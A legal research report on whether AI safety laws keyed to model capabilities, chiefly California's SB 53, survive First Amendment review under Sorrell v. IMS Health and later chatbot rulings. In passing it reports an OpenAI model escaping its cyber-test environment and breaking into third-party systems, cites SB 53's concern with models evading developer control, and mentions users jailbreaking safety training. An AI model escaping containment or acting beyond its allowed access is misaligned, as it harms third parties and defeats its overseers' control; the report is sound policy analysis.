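# Informational and Functional AI Capabilities: Can Safety Triggers Based on Action Withstand Free Speech Challenge?

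## What is a capability trigger, and when does free speech law apply to it?

Some laws impose duties on a company because of what its AI model can do. A company whose model could help someone make a nerve agent, or could break into a power company's network without human direction, has obligations that a company with a weaker model does not. A capability trigger is the legal condition that creates those obligations. It has three parts: a fact about a model (what it can do, or risks doing), a party the law binds, and a duty or restriction that follows.

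In the United States, any such law must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In some of the dangers that worry legislators, a language model only supplies text, such as instructions that a person then uses to do something terrible. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, so a trigger based on what a model can tell people invites a constitutional challenge. Other dangers come from what a model does through a computer. Legislators who want their safety laws to survive have good reason to ask whether, and how far, a trigger based on these dangers avoids that challenge.

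### SB 53 and its definition of catastrophic risk

The best example on the books is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The governor approved it on September 29, 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Its central term is "catastrophic risk". In the full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, that means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

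- (A) providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon;
- (B) engaging in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- (C) evading "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The legislature then excluded some risks. Information from a model does not count if it is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either, nor does harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

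Legislators can set a stricter or looser standard for the triggering fact. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared that law with New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill. The bill required that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's.

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Coverage therefore depends on the size of the training run and of the company, and no official has to find that a model is dangerous first. Capability becomes relevant through the framework that a large developer must publish. Among other things, the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model has capabilities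 that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations it applies in response. The developer must comply with its own framework or face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

California had earlier considered a purer capability trigger in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the bill would have required developers to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities, or else take precautions against their use. The dangerous capability itself would have triggered the heavier duty. This matters for free speech law because a capability such as "expert-level assistance" with weapons plainly has a subject matter, unlike a count of computing operations.

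### How a court reviews a law under the First Amendment

A court first decides whether the law regulates speech at all. For AI this is contested, and the answer may differ between parts of the same system. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, make up a working model. Lawyers who call weights speech usually start from 1990s court decisions that protected computer code. Lawfare rejected the comparison on the grounds that no human writes weights or can read them in raw form, so they almost never express anything from one person to another.

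Mark and Scher (2025), two researchers who favour restricting dangerous models, reach a similar conclusion in their legal analysis *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. They rely heavily on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which the man who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle challenged the requirement to get a government licence before publishing it. The trial court agreed with him that software could be speech. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court declined to extend that to object code, the version meant for machines, because it does not communicate with humans. They add that *Bernstein* does not bind later courts and that the status of software remains unsettled.

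Whether free speech law protects a model's outputs is harder to settle. Lawfare observed that a chatbot can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about it, so the description is hardly their speech, or the user's. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, considers the reader instead of the speaker. Writing for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech advocacy group, he compares chatbot answers to books and relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In that case, two foragers needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had judged safe from an encyclopedia's descriptions, and the appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable.

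*Winter* decided product liability and negligence claims, and the judges mentioned only a "gentle tug" from the First Amendment, so it proves less than Tone's use of it suggests. Still, a reader's interest in learning something is not obviously weaker because no human wrote the text. Lawfare's article concedes that listeners have rights in AI output, though it argues for a milder form of review. It seems safest to assume that courts will find some protected speech in a model's answers to people.

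If the law affects speech, the court next looks at why it applies. A content-based law applies because of the subject or message of a communication. An incidental burden is a restriction on speech that results from a law aimed at something else. Lawfare gives the example of a burn ban in a dry year, which stops protesters from burning effigies but exists to prevent wildfires. A ban on burning effigies of politicians would be content-based.

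That classification largely fixes the level of scrutiny, meaning how hard the court presses the government to justify the law. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), laid out the scheme:

| Level of review | When it applies | What must hold for the law to stand |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech for its content | A compelling interest, narrow tailoring, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |
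| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens protected speech only incidentally | An important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and not substantially more burden on speech than necessary |
| Rational-basis review | The law restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, or no speech at all | A rational connection to a legitimate interest |

The level of scrutiny often decides the case. The Texas law in *Free Speech Coalition* required certain pornographic websites to check that visitors were adults. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that Texas may keep such material from children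 and that adults have no right to avoid an age check, so the burden on adults was incidental.

Justice Kagan thought strict scrutiny plainly applied because the law impeded adults' access to speech they have a right to see, based on the content of that speech. "Case closed," she wrote, as quoted in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites* (Howe, 2025). The statute was defined by its subject matter, yet the nine justices split over what it was aimed at. That disagreement has high stakes because, according to the official syllabus, strict scrutiny does its job only if it is "almost always fatal in fact".

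Governments therefore often argue that a law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. Colorado made this argument when a counsellor who only talks with her clients challenged its ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), writing, "All she does is speak, and speech is all Colorado seeks to regulate" (opinion at FindLaw). The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) reports that strict scrutiny applied because the law regulated the counsellor's speech based on her viewpoint.

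If a safety law faced strict scrutiny, the government could easily show a compelling interest, since nobody is likely to deny that preventing mass casualties is one. It would have more trouble showing that no less restrictive rule would work. Intermediate scrutiny would not require it to rule out less restrictive alternatives.

A safety law can also raise a First Amendment problem by compelling the developer to speak. xAI is challenging a different California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal trial judge found that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment, treating the disclosures as commercial speech that helps customers choose between models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts the ruling. xAI wants strict scrutiny,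 and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad win on appeal could also endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53. The appeals panel appeared skeptical of xAI at the hearing, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The dispute is over the duty to disclose, and a law whose trigger rests entirely on action could still impose a duty that compels speech.

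### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text, though some models also handle images and sound. It becomes an AI agent, able to take steps in the world towards a goal, when developers connect it to a scaffold. The scaffold is ordinary software that runs the model's commands and returns the results.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to free up space on a company server. The scaffold sends the model that request and a description of the available tools, including a command line. The model outputs a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names the tool and gives a command, such as one to list the largest folders. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the command on the server and adds the resulting list to the model's input. The model then outputs another tool call, perhaps one that deletes a folder, and the scaffold runs that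 too. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the scaffold stops it, and the employee may never look at the steps in between.

At each step, the model only writes text. If it had written the same deletion command in a chat window, the employee could have learned from it, distrusted it, or typed it in. With a scaffold attached, the command runs and the folder is deleted. The developer can use identical weights in both cases.

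Tone describes a more serious case than a lost folder, in which an OpenAI model undergoing internal tests of its cyber capabilities exploited a vulnerability to escape its test environment, reached the internet and broke into third-party systems. Although he is a free speech advocate, he thinks the First Amendment "may recede" where liability targets such actions. The difficulty, he says, is that the same model will often serve as both chatbot and agent, so the legal line will run "through the middle of a single system".

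### Informational and functional capability

In this report, a capability is informational if it leads to harm through a person who learns something from the model and acts on it. A capability is functional if the harm comes from operations the AI system itself carries out, without anyone needing to read its output. SB 53 doesn't use these labels or sort its three branches between them, so the sorting here is an interpretation of the statute.

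One way to tell informational capabilities from functional ones is to imagine that nobody reads what the model writes. Branch (A) is informational because expert-level assistance is mostly harmless if nobody receives it. The exclusion for publicly accessible information fits this branch closely, since it depends on what a reader could have learned elsewhere. Branches (B) and (C) are functional because a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control can happen whether or not anyone is reading. Every agent combines a model with other software, but the exclusion for harm in combination with other software does not much affect this classification, because it covers only harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

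"Functional" is also used in a looser sense that would blur this distinction. Lawfare defended SB 1047 by arguing that it regulated model weights for what they do, not what they express, and included enabling a biological weapon among the things weights do. In that sense nearly any capability is functional, including writing a recipe. The definitions above depend instead on how the harm reaches its victim, which is closer to what a court would need to know if the challenger is a reader who wants the information.

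The sorting is still imperfect. Branch (A) would also cover an agent that assisted with a weapon through actions, such as ordering ingredients and running laboratory equipment. Branch (B) includes extortion and "theft by false pretense", crimes that a model would commit largely in words and that succeed only if someone reads or believes those words.

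## What did Sorrell v. IMS Health decide about information?

*Sorrell* concerned how drug companies market drugs to doctors. The Supreme Court treated information as speech, but that treatment binds later courts, including any that review an AI law, only as far as the Court needed it to decide the case.

### Prescription records in Vermont

When a Vermont pharmacy filled a prescription, it recorded the prescriber, the drug, the dose, and the patient's age and gender. Pharmacies sold these records to data companies, including IMS Health. According to the Second Circuit's 2010 ruling in the same case, *IMS Health Inc. v. Sorrell*, the companies combined the records to show each doctor's prescribing habits and sold the results, without patient information, mainly to drug manufacturers.

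The manufacturers wanted the data for "detailing", which means sending salespeople to doctors' offices with medical studies and free samples. A detailer who knew that a doctor usually prescribed a competitor's drug could prepare a pitch against it. According to the First Circuit's ruling on a similar New Hampshire law, *IMS Health, Inc. v. Ayotte* (2008), IMS Health and one other company processed several billion prescriptions a year, and manufacturers spent roughly $4 billion on detailing in 2000. Detailers promoted brand-name drugs because visits cost too much to be worth making for cheap generics.

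Vermont responded with a statute in 2007. Unless the doctor consented, pharmacies and insurers could not sell the records or let anyone use them to market drugs, and manufacturers could not use them for marketing. Health researchers and law enforcement, among others, could still get the data. The same statute funded a programme to teach doctors about cost-effective prescribing. The legislature wrote in formal findings that the goals of drug marketing "are often in conflict with the goals of the state", a statement that seriously weakened the state's case in court.

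Three data companies and an association of drug manufacturers sued. The trial judge upheld the law, but the Second Circuit reversed. By then the First Circuit had upheld New Hampshire's law in *Ayotte*, and in 2010 it followed *Ayotte* in upholding a similar law in Maine. The Congressional Research Service report *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* calls the Vermont statute "functionally identical" to the laws the First Circuit upheld. The Supreme Court took the case to settle the disagreement, and on June 23, 2011, struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three.

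### Information as beef jerky

*Ayotte* was the best authority Vermont had, and a state might make a similar argument about AI today. Judge Selya, writing for the First Circuit, thought New Hampshire had regulated conduct, because the data companies harvested, refined and sold a commodity. In his view they were asking for special treatment because their product was information "instead of, say, beef jerky". He relied on an old principle that conduct is not immune from regulation just because people carry it out partly through language. The companies could still gather the data, analyse it and sell it to anyone who would not use it for detailing. On that view the law needed only a rational basis, which the companies conceded it had. Selya held in the alternative that the law would pass the test for restrictions on commercial speech.

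The New Hampshire ruling was narrower than the beef jerky line suggests. No drug company had sued there, so the court considered only the data companies' own transactions, not the detailer's conversation with the doctor. In Vermont, drug manufacturers were plaintiffs, and the statute directly barred them from using the data in their marketing.

Although Selya was the judge most willing to call data a commodity, he also rejected New Hampshire's boldest argument, that the First Amendment lets a state forbid any "use" of information as long as it leaves disclosure alone. He wrote that this would make the state's power over the flow of information nearly absolute.

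### The majority's reasoning

Justice Kennedy's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc* (2011) began with the text of Vermont's law and the people it did not restrict. Researchers could buy the records, and academics could apparently use them to argue against brand-name drugs, but detailers could not use them to argue for those drugs. The law was therefore content-based and speaker-based, because it distinguished between people by what they wanted to say and who they were. The legislature's findings made the law's purpose clear, and Kennedy concluded that in practice it discriminated against a viewpoint.

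The Court therefore applied heightened scrutiny. Kennedy did not specify which level of review this meant, because he thought Vermont would lose even under the milder test for commercial speech. That test requires a state to show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is drawn to achieve it. Detailers could still visit doctors and talk to them, but a content-based burden on speech needs the same justification as a ban.

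One of Vermont's arguments against heightened scrutiny was that the law was a mere commercial regulation. Kennedy agreed that laws directed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally, and he gave examples. A ban on race-based hiring may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. An ordinance against outdoor fires may stop someone from burning a flag. Antitrust law may prohibit an agreement in restraint of trade, even though people make agreements with words. But he wrote that Vermont had aimed its law at certain content and particular speakers, so the burden on speech was not incidental.

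The state also compared the records to government information, because pharmacies collected them under a legal mandate. Kennedy replied that private parties held the records and that Vermont was stopping them from passing on what they already had.

Justice Kennedy then addressed the argument that selling and using data is conduct rather than speech. The First Circuit had treated prescription data as a commodity like beef jerky, while courts in the Vermont litigation had compared a ban on selling the records to a ban on selling cookbooks, laboratory results or train schedules. Kennedy clearly favored the second comparison. He wrote that the Court had already held that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and he cited cases about an illegally intercepted conversation, beer labels and a credit report. He saw "a strong argument" that the prescription records were speech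 too.

Vermont had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech. Kennedy said the Court did not need to consider it, because the case came out the same way even if the records were a mere commodity. He compared Vermont's statute to a law prohibiting trade magazines from buying or using ink. Ink expresses nothing, but denying it to one kind of publisher would burden what that publisher could say.

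Even if a court held that model weights are not speech, a developer could use the ink example to argue that a state law regulating them burdens speech by restricting its raw materials. That argument would succeed only if the law singled out models for the content of their output, as Vermont had singled out detailers.

Vermont still had to justify its law. Its privacy argument failed because pharmacies could share the records with almost anyone except marketers. Kennedy wrote that a statute allowing disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances would present "quite a different case". He also rejected the complaint that detailers harassed doctors, since doctors can refuse to see them.

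Vermont's argument about cost and public health relied on the claim that doctors who heard a tailored pitch from detailers would prescribe expensive drugs. Kennedy answered that if detailing had this effect, it was because doctors found it persuasive, and "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it". A state also could not burden speech because it feared that people would make bad decisions with truthful information.

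That is awkward for any trigger based on informational capability, where the worry is that someone will learn something true and act on it. But Kennedy qualified the point about persuasion with the words "absent circumstances far from those presented here". The listeners in Sorrell were trained doctors choosing between lawful drugs, and Vermont never claimed that the detailers were misleading them. It would be a stretch to read the passage as settling what a state may do about instructions for a nerve agent.

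### Holding and dictum

In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court held that a law restricting the availability and use of information according to the speaker and the message must survive heightened scrutiny, and that Vermont's law did not. Lower courts must follow a holding, which is what the Court had to decide to reach its result. Other remarks in the opinion are dicta, which carry weight but are not binding.

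The sentence about information is not part of that holding, because Kennedy said he could resolve the case even assuming the records were a commodity. But he presented the sentence as a report of what the Court had already held, so a judge who wanted to disregard it would also have to address the earlier cases. The official syllabus, a summary without legal force, gives the rule but omits the words "strong argument", so readers who rely on it get a firmer impression than the opinion supports.

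The passage on incidental burdens has much the same standing. Kennedy stated the principle but found that it did not save Vermont's law, so the case did not turn on his examples of the hiring sign and the burning flag, which also come from earlier cases. A developer attacking a capability trigger will quote the sentence about information, and a state defending a functional trigger will quote the sentence about conduct, but neither can claim that *Sorrell* settled the matter.

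Bhagwat (2012), a law professor at the University of California, Davis, read the case in a similar way in his paper *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, soon after the decision. He thought the Court had touched on but avoided the fundamental question of whether a flat restriction on disclosing data, with no special rule for marketing, abridges free speech.

### Breyer's dissent

Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justices Ginsburg and Kagan, accepted that the law affected expression, since it deprived companies of data that would help them write better sales messages. He did not argue that data is a mere commodity. But he thought the effect on speech was modest and came from an ordinary effort to regulate an industry. He reasoned that Vermont had neither forbidden nor forced anyone to say anything, and that pharmacies had the records only because the government required them to keep them. He would have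 asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's legitimate aims, giving the legislature considerable deference.

Breyer's main objection was that "content-based" and "speaker-based" describe nearly all regulation. Electricity regulators oversee company statements, but only those about electricity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the labelling of drugs but not of furniture. A car dealer who obtains credit scores for customers seeking loans may not use them to look for new customers. He warned that if such distinctions are enough to trigger heightened scrutiny, courts will end up second-guessing routine economic policy. He compared that prospect to the *Lochner* era of the early twentieth century, when judges struck down economic laws they thought unwise.

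Breyer also disputed Kennedy's account of the facts, in which Vermont silenced one side of a debate and supplied the other with prescribing data. He found no evidence in the record that anyone in Vermont used the data to promote generics, or that it circulated widely. He would have upheld the law even under the usual test for commercial speech.

Breyer thought the majority's reasoning also put the FDA's limits on drug promotion in doubt. The FDA did not let manufacturers promote a drug for uses it had not approved, though independent researchers could discuss those uses freely. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the Second Circuit relied on *Sorrell* to throw out the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a drug for unapproved uses.

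A state cannot rely on his dissent to defend an AI law, but the difficulty he described remains. A rule for models that can help with biological weapons has a subject matter, just as a rule on drug labels does, and *Sorrell* gives judges little guidance on when a subject matter is an ordinary regulatory category and when it is a sign of censorship.

### Broad and narrow readings

Advocates began overstating the information passage on the day the decision came out. Berin Szoka, president of TechFreedom, a technology think tank that had filed a brief against Vermont's law, said in *Szoka Statement on Supreme Court's Sorrell v. IMS* that the Court had "unequivocally declared" that information is speech. "Unequivocally" seems too strong, because the Court declined to consider an exception.

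On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had supported Vermont, reads *Sorrell* very narrowly. In *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), a brief defending a New Jersey law that restricts disclosure of certain officials' home addresses, EPIC argues that the Court held only that viewpoint-discriminatory limits on the flow of information trigger First Amendment scrutiny. That reading is too narrow, because Kennedy said that a content-based and speaker-based burden was enough to trigger scrutiny, and he treated viewpoint discrimination as a further, more serious problem.

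Scholars worried about privacy law mostly fall between these positions. Shah (2020) argued that *Sorrell* invalidates many data privacy laws but leaves some regulation possible. Cinnamon (2025), in *You Have the Right to Be Deleted*, still treated the ruling as a threat to laws on data brokers, and wrote that one step in it was a finding that Vermont's law affected "speech, not conduct". Kennedy did reject Vermont's argument that the law regulated conduct, but he avoided making the result depend on the records being speech.

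Judges have disagreed about the broad reading of *Sorrell*. It succeeded at first in a challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which limits how online services use children's data. According to Mei's *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026), the challengers argued that the law restricts the availability and use of information in the way *Sorrell* condemned. In 2023 the trial judge in *NetChoice v. Bonta* agreed and blocked the law, quoting the passage on creating and disseminating information. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld her order only as to the law's required impact reports and sent the rest back for closer analysis, so her ruling on data did not become appellate precedent.

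In 2021 an Illinois trial judge was more cautious about Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs posted online and claimed a First Amendment right to do so despite the state's biometric privacy law. The judge accepted that the company's activity had some protection, applied intermediate scrutiny and let the suit continue. The parties settled in May 2022, before any higher court could decide whether extracting a faceprint from a public photograph creates information in *Sorrell*'s sense (Devany 2023, *Clearview AI's First Amendment*).

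*Clearview* is probably the closer analogy for AI, because the company used software to turn data into a tool. If other courts follow it, a developer who calls something information will get First Amendment review, but not strict scrutiny.

### From Sorrell to AI triggers

Applying the argument from *Sorrell* to AI requires a further step, because Kennedy was discussing records that people compile and sell to other people. Barthold (2026), in the TechFreedom paper *AI + 1A*, relies on the public's right to receive information regardless of its source. "AI outputs are information," he says in the statement that TechFreedom published with the paper. Others are less sure, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes free speech doctrine as lacking a clear account of who, if anyone, is speaking when AI generates the output.

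With Barthold's step included, the case against capability triggers looks like this:

1. Creating and disseminating information is speech.
2. A model's answers are information, and people have a right to receive them even if no human wrote them.
3. A capability trigger imposes duties because of what a model can tell people. **(A functional trigger denies this premise.)**
4. A law that burdens speech because of its content must survive heightened scrutiny, even if it bans nothing.
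5. The government cannot justify such a law by pointing to what people might do with truthful information.
6. So a capability trigger is unconstitutional unless the government has some other justification.

Premise 3 is true of SB 53's branch on weapons assistance but false of its branch on unsupervised cyberattacks. Without premise 3 the conclusion does not follow, and the state can argue that its law resembles the ban on outdoor fires. Premise 5 is also open to attack, because Kennedy was thinking of doctors and drug prices.

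Careful drafting alone is not enough to deny premise 3. Kennedy imagined a government that tried to frustrate a demonstration by requiring two years' notice for any parade permit. The law would be neutral on its face but unconstitutional because of its purpose. A legislature that defined its trigger by action, but explained in its findings that it feared what chatbots tell people, would give its opponents the kind of evidence that helped defeat Vermont's law.

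Another challenge does not depend on premise 3. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that the model itself is speech, because people choose the text that goes into it and the weights encode that text. On his view, a law aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models faces strict scrutiny, whatever fact triggers the law. He leaves room for targeted rules on hazardous uses and capabilities, which supports a functional trigger. But the duties in SB 53 begin with a developer and a training run, well before anyone has used the model for anything hazardous.

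## Is a trigger about weapons knowledge a restriction on speech?

Branch (A) of SB 53, which covers weapons assistance, is about as purely informational as a trigger can be. If the argument from *Sorrell* works against any AI safety law, it should work against this one.

### Why the trigger looks content-based

Testing a model for this capability requires asking it about weapons, reading the answers and judging how much a reader would learn from them. Suppose two models are the same size and cost the same to train, but one explains toxicology well and French poetry badly, while the other does the reverse. Only the toxicology model is likely to make its developer record a weapons risk, and only because of the subject it explains well. A duty that depends on subject matter is content-based in the ordinary sense.

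Some supporters of regulation accept that safety rules must look at the content of models' outputs. One is Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks from AI. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, he argues that nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to write a legal standard for safe ones, and that no rule about training data would guarantee a safe model. He concludes that regulators have to let developers train a model, then examine its outputs and attach consequences to them.

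Salib thinks the law might need to respond when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, as well as when it gives the most dangerous answers. Users regularly get around a model's safety training with clever prompts, which is called jailbreaking, and a model that gives the lesser answers suggests it could be jailbroken into explaining something worse. Such a rule would cover a good deal of information that people may lawfully read.

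California can point out that SB 53 is viewpoint-neutral because it applies equally to models whose output condemns chemical weapons and models whose output praises them, whereas Vermont's law disfavoured one side of an argument about drugs. But *Sorrell* did not make viewpoint discrimination a condition of heightened scrutiny.

The state also argues that SB 53 forbids no particular answer. The law covers developers based on computing power and mostly requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. That makes it different from a ban, but *Sorrell* also held that content-based burdens need the same justification as bans. If a developer's framework leads it to make the model refuse certain questions, the reader gets no answer, just as they would under a ban. California would have a much stronger case if a court decided that a model's answers are not speech.

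### Whose speech is a model's answer?

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) are inclined to think the First Amendment protects AI output, and they ask which people's rights would be at stake.

They begin with the company, which chooses the training data and uses human ratings to shape the answers, much as a publisher hires reporters and sets house rules. They are lukewarm about this argument, because companies do many things that influence what they say and the First Amendment presumably doesn't cover every hiring decision. They mention that the legal scholar Dan Burk compares AI text to patterns in clouds, where people see a meaning that nobody intended, but reply that developers design these systems to produce text that humans will understand.

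They put most weight on the reader's interests. Courts have protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda in large part for the sake of the audience. Aristotle has no constitutional rights because he is dead, but readers clearly have a protected interest in his work. If a state barred AI programs from discussing abortion or climate change, the law would keep people from arguments they might find persuasive, whoever or whatever composed the text. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) similarly warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection for output, the government would have almost limitless power over what AI may tell people.

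Volokh and his co-authors also point to users who write with AI, and argue that a chatbot deserves the same protection as a camera. Several appeals courts protect the filming of police officers in public because the footage becomes part of what the person filming later says.

Salib thinks nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through a model's answer. He once asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem put cream in a dish that traditionally has none. If the poem were his speech, the mistake would be his, which seems absurd. OpenAI did not mean to say anything about pasta either. The model has no constitutional rights. Foreign citizens abroad also lack them, as does a talking cat, according to the Eleventh Circuit. A corporation can assert only the rights of the people behind it, so attributing the text to a company gives it no further protection.

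Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) take a harder line in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that a model has no intention to communicate, so its outputs are not speech and readers have a weak right to receive them or none. This makes the reader's right depend on a disputed theory about what goes on inside a model. Salib's own view is more practical. A hypothesis or a political argument can be just as useful to a reader when a machine produced it, which is a good reason to give the reader some protection.

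### A right to listen

The important question for a weapons trigger is how much First Amendment protection AI answers receive. Salib starts from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused entry to a Belgian Marxist invited to speak at Stanford. Although he had no First Amendment rights, the American professors who wanted to hear him did. The Supreme Court still upheld the refusal, requiring little more than a "legitimate and bona fide" reason, even though the statute singled out people who advocated communism. If the same test applied to AI answers, a state could defend a weapons trigger with a brief justification.

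The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that *Kleindienst* was about immigration. Salib answers with two other cases. *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) was also an immigration case, but the union organiser whom the government wanted to deport already lived in the United States. He therefore had speech rights, and the Court protected him strongly. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration, the Court let California prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular inmates, and it required only a substantial reason.

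Salib's argument is clever but probably claims too much. Judges habitually defer to officials at the border and in prisons, but a person typing a question at home is in neither setting. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), recipients defeated a content-based law that made Americans register before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the sender was a foreign government without First Amendment rights. Salib reads the case as one about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. Volokh and colleagues read it as one about listeners' rights, which fits better with the Court's reliance on "the addressee's First Amendment rights". *Lamont* doesn't settle how strictly a court should review a limit on chatbots.

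Salib's second model treats AI output as a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker or a television cable. Laws that restrict such tools usually face intermediate scrutiny, though Volokh and his co-authors disagree with this approach and would give AI programs the full protection that the internet has. A weapons trigger would fit Salib's second model badly, because intermediate scrutiny requires an interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and here the state is worried about what the reader will learn. Kennedy's example of a law denying ink to trade magazines supports the same conclusion.

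### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida faced this question after a 14-year-old, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots modelled on *Game of Thrones* characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, along with its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users had a right to receive the chatbots' output.

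Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, just as a beer vendor had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. Then she asked whether the chatbot's output was speech in the first place. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects. Conway thought it had not explained in what respect they were alike, or why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. (An LLM is a large language model.)

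Conway found more help in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where Justice Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful and should be removed. Conway saw a resemblance to Character Technologies and said she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech "at this stage" of the case. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reads "at this stage" as a sign of discomfort with a new legal question.

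*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), a blunter commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the video game comparison and objects to Conway's use of Barrett's opinion. Barrett was asking whether the platform's owners had expressed anything by removing posts. The objection has force because that question is about a speaker's rights, while the company in *Garcia* was relying on its listeners' rights. Conway allowed the company to assert those rights, but then decided the point by looking for a speaker.

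No higher court will review her reasoning in that case. The parties settled, and Conway confirmed the dismissal on January 7, 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. Her ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. A listener challenging a weapons trigger would have to answer her reasoning, but only as an argument.

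### Rulings since Garcia

A Delaware trial judge has since treated a chatbot's words as capable of causing legal harm, as a person's words can. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator, sued Google, alleging that its AI had invented accusations of serious crimes against him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams let the suit go ahead in July. She found that Starbuck had adequately alleged publication to third parties, partly because Google's AI had generated a statement that it gave the false statements to 2,843,917 users.

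If output can defame someone, it must convey something to whoever reads it, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that nobody can have a speech interest in it. But the case offers little other support for a listener's claim. Google did not contend that the statements were true, and the law has long allowed people to sue over false accusations. A reader who wants accurate information about a dangerous subject has a different claim, which was not at issue in Adams.

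Two rulings on social media show how courts can avoid the question. On June 9, 2026, a California state judge let stand a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge separated liability for a product's design from liability for its content. In August a federal judge refused to block California's rules on personalised feeds, part of a statute meant to protect children from social media addiction. According to *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026), TikTok, Meta and YouTube had argued that the rules burdened their speech and their users'. EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the state, says the judge agreed with its view that functions designed only to maximise engagement are not expressive.

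After both rulings, people can still find and read every post, so the distinction between design and content does little to defend a weapons trigger. An endless feed may harm a teenager whatever it contains, but an answer about a pathogen is dangerous only because of its content.

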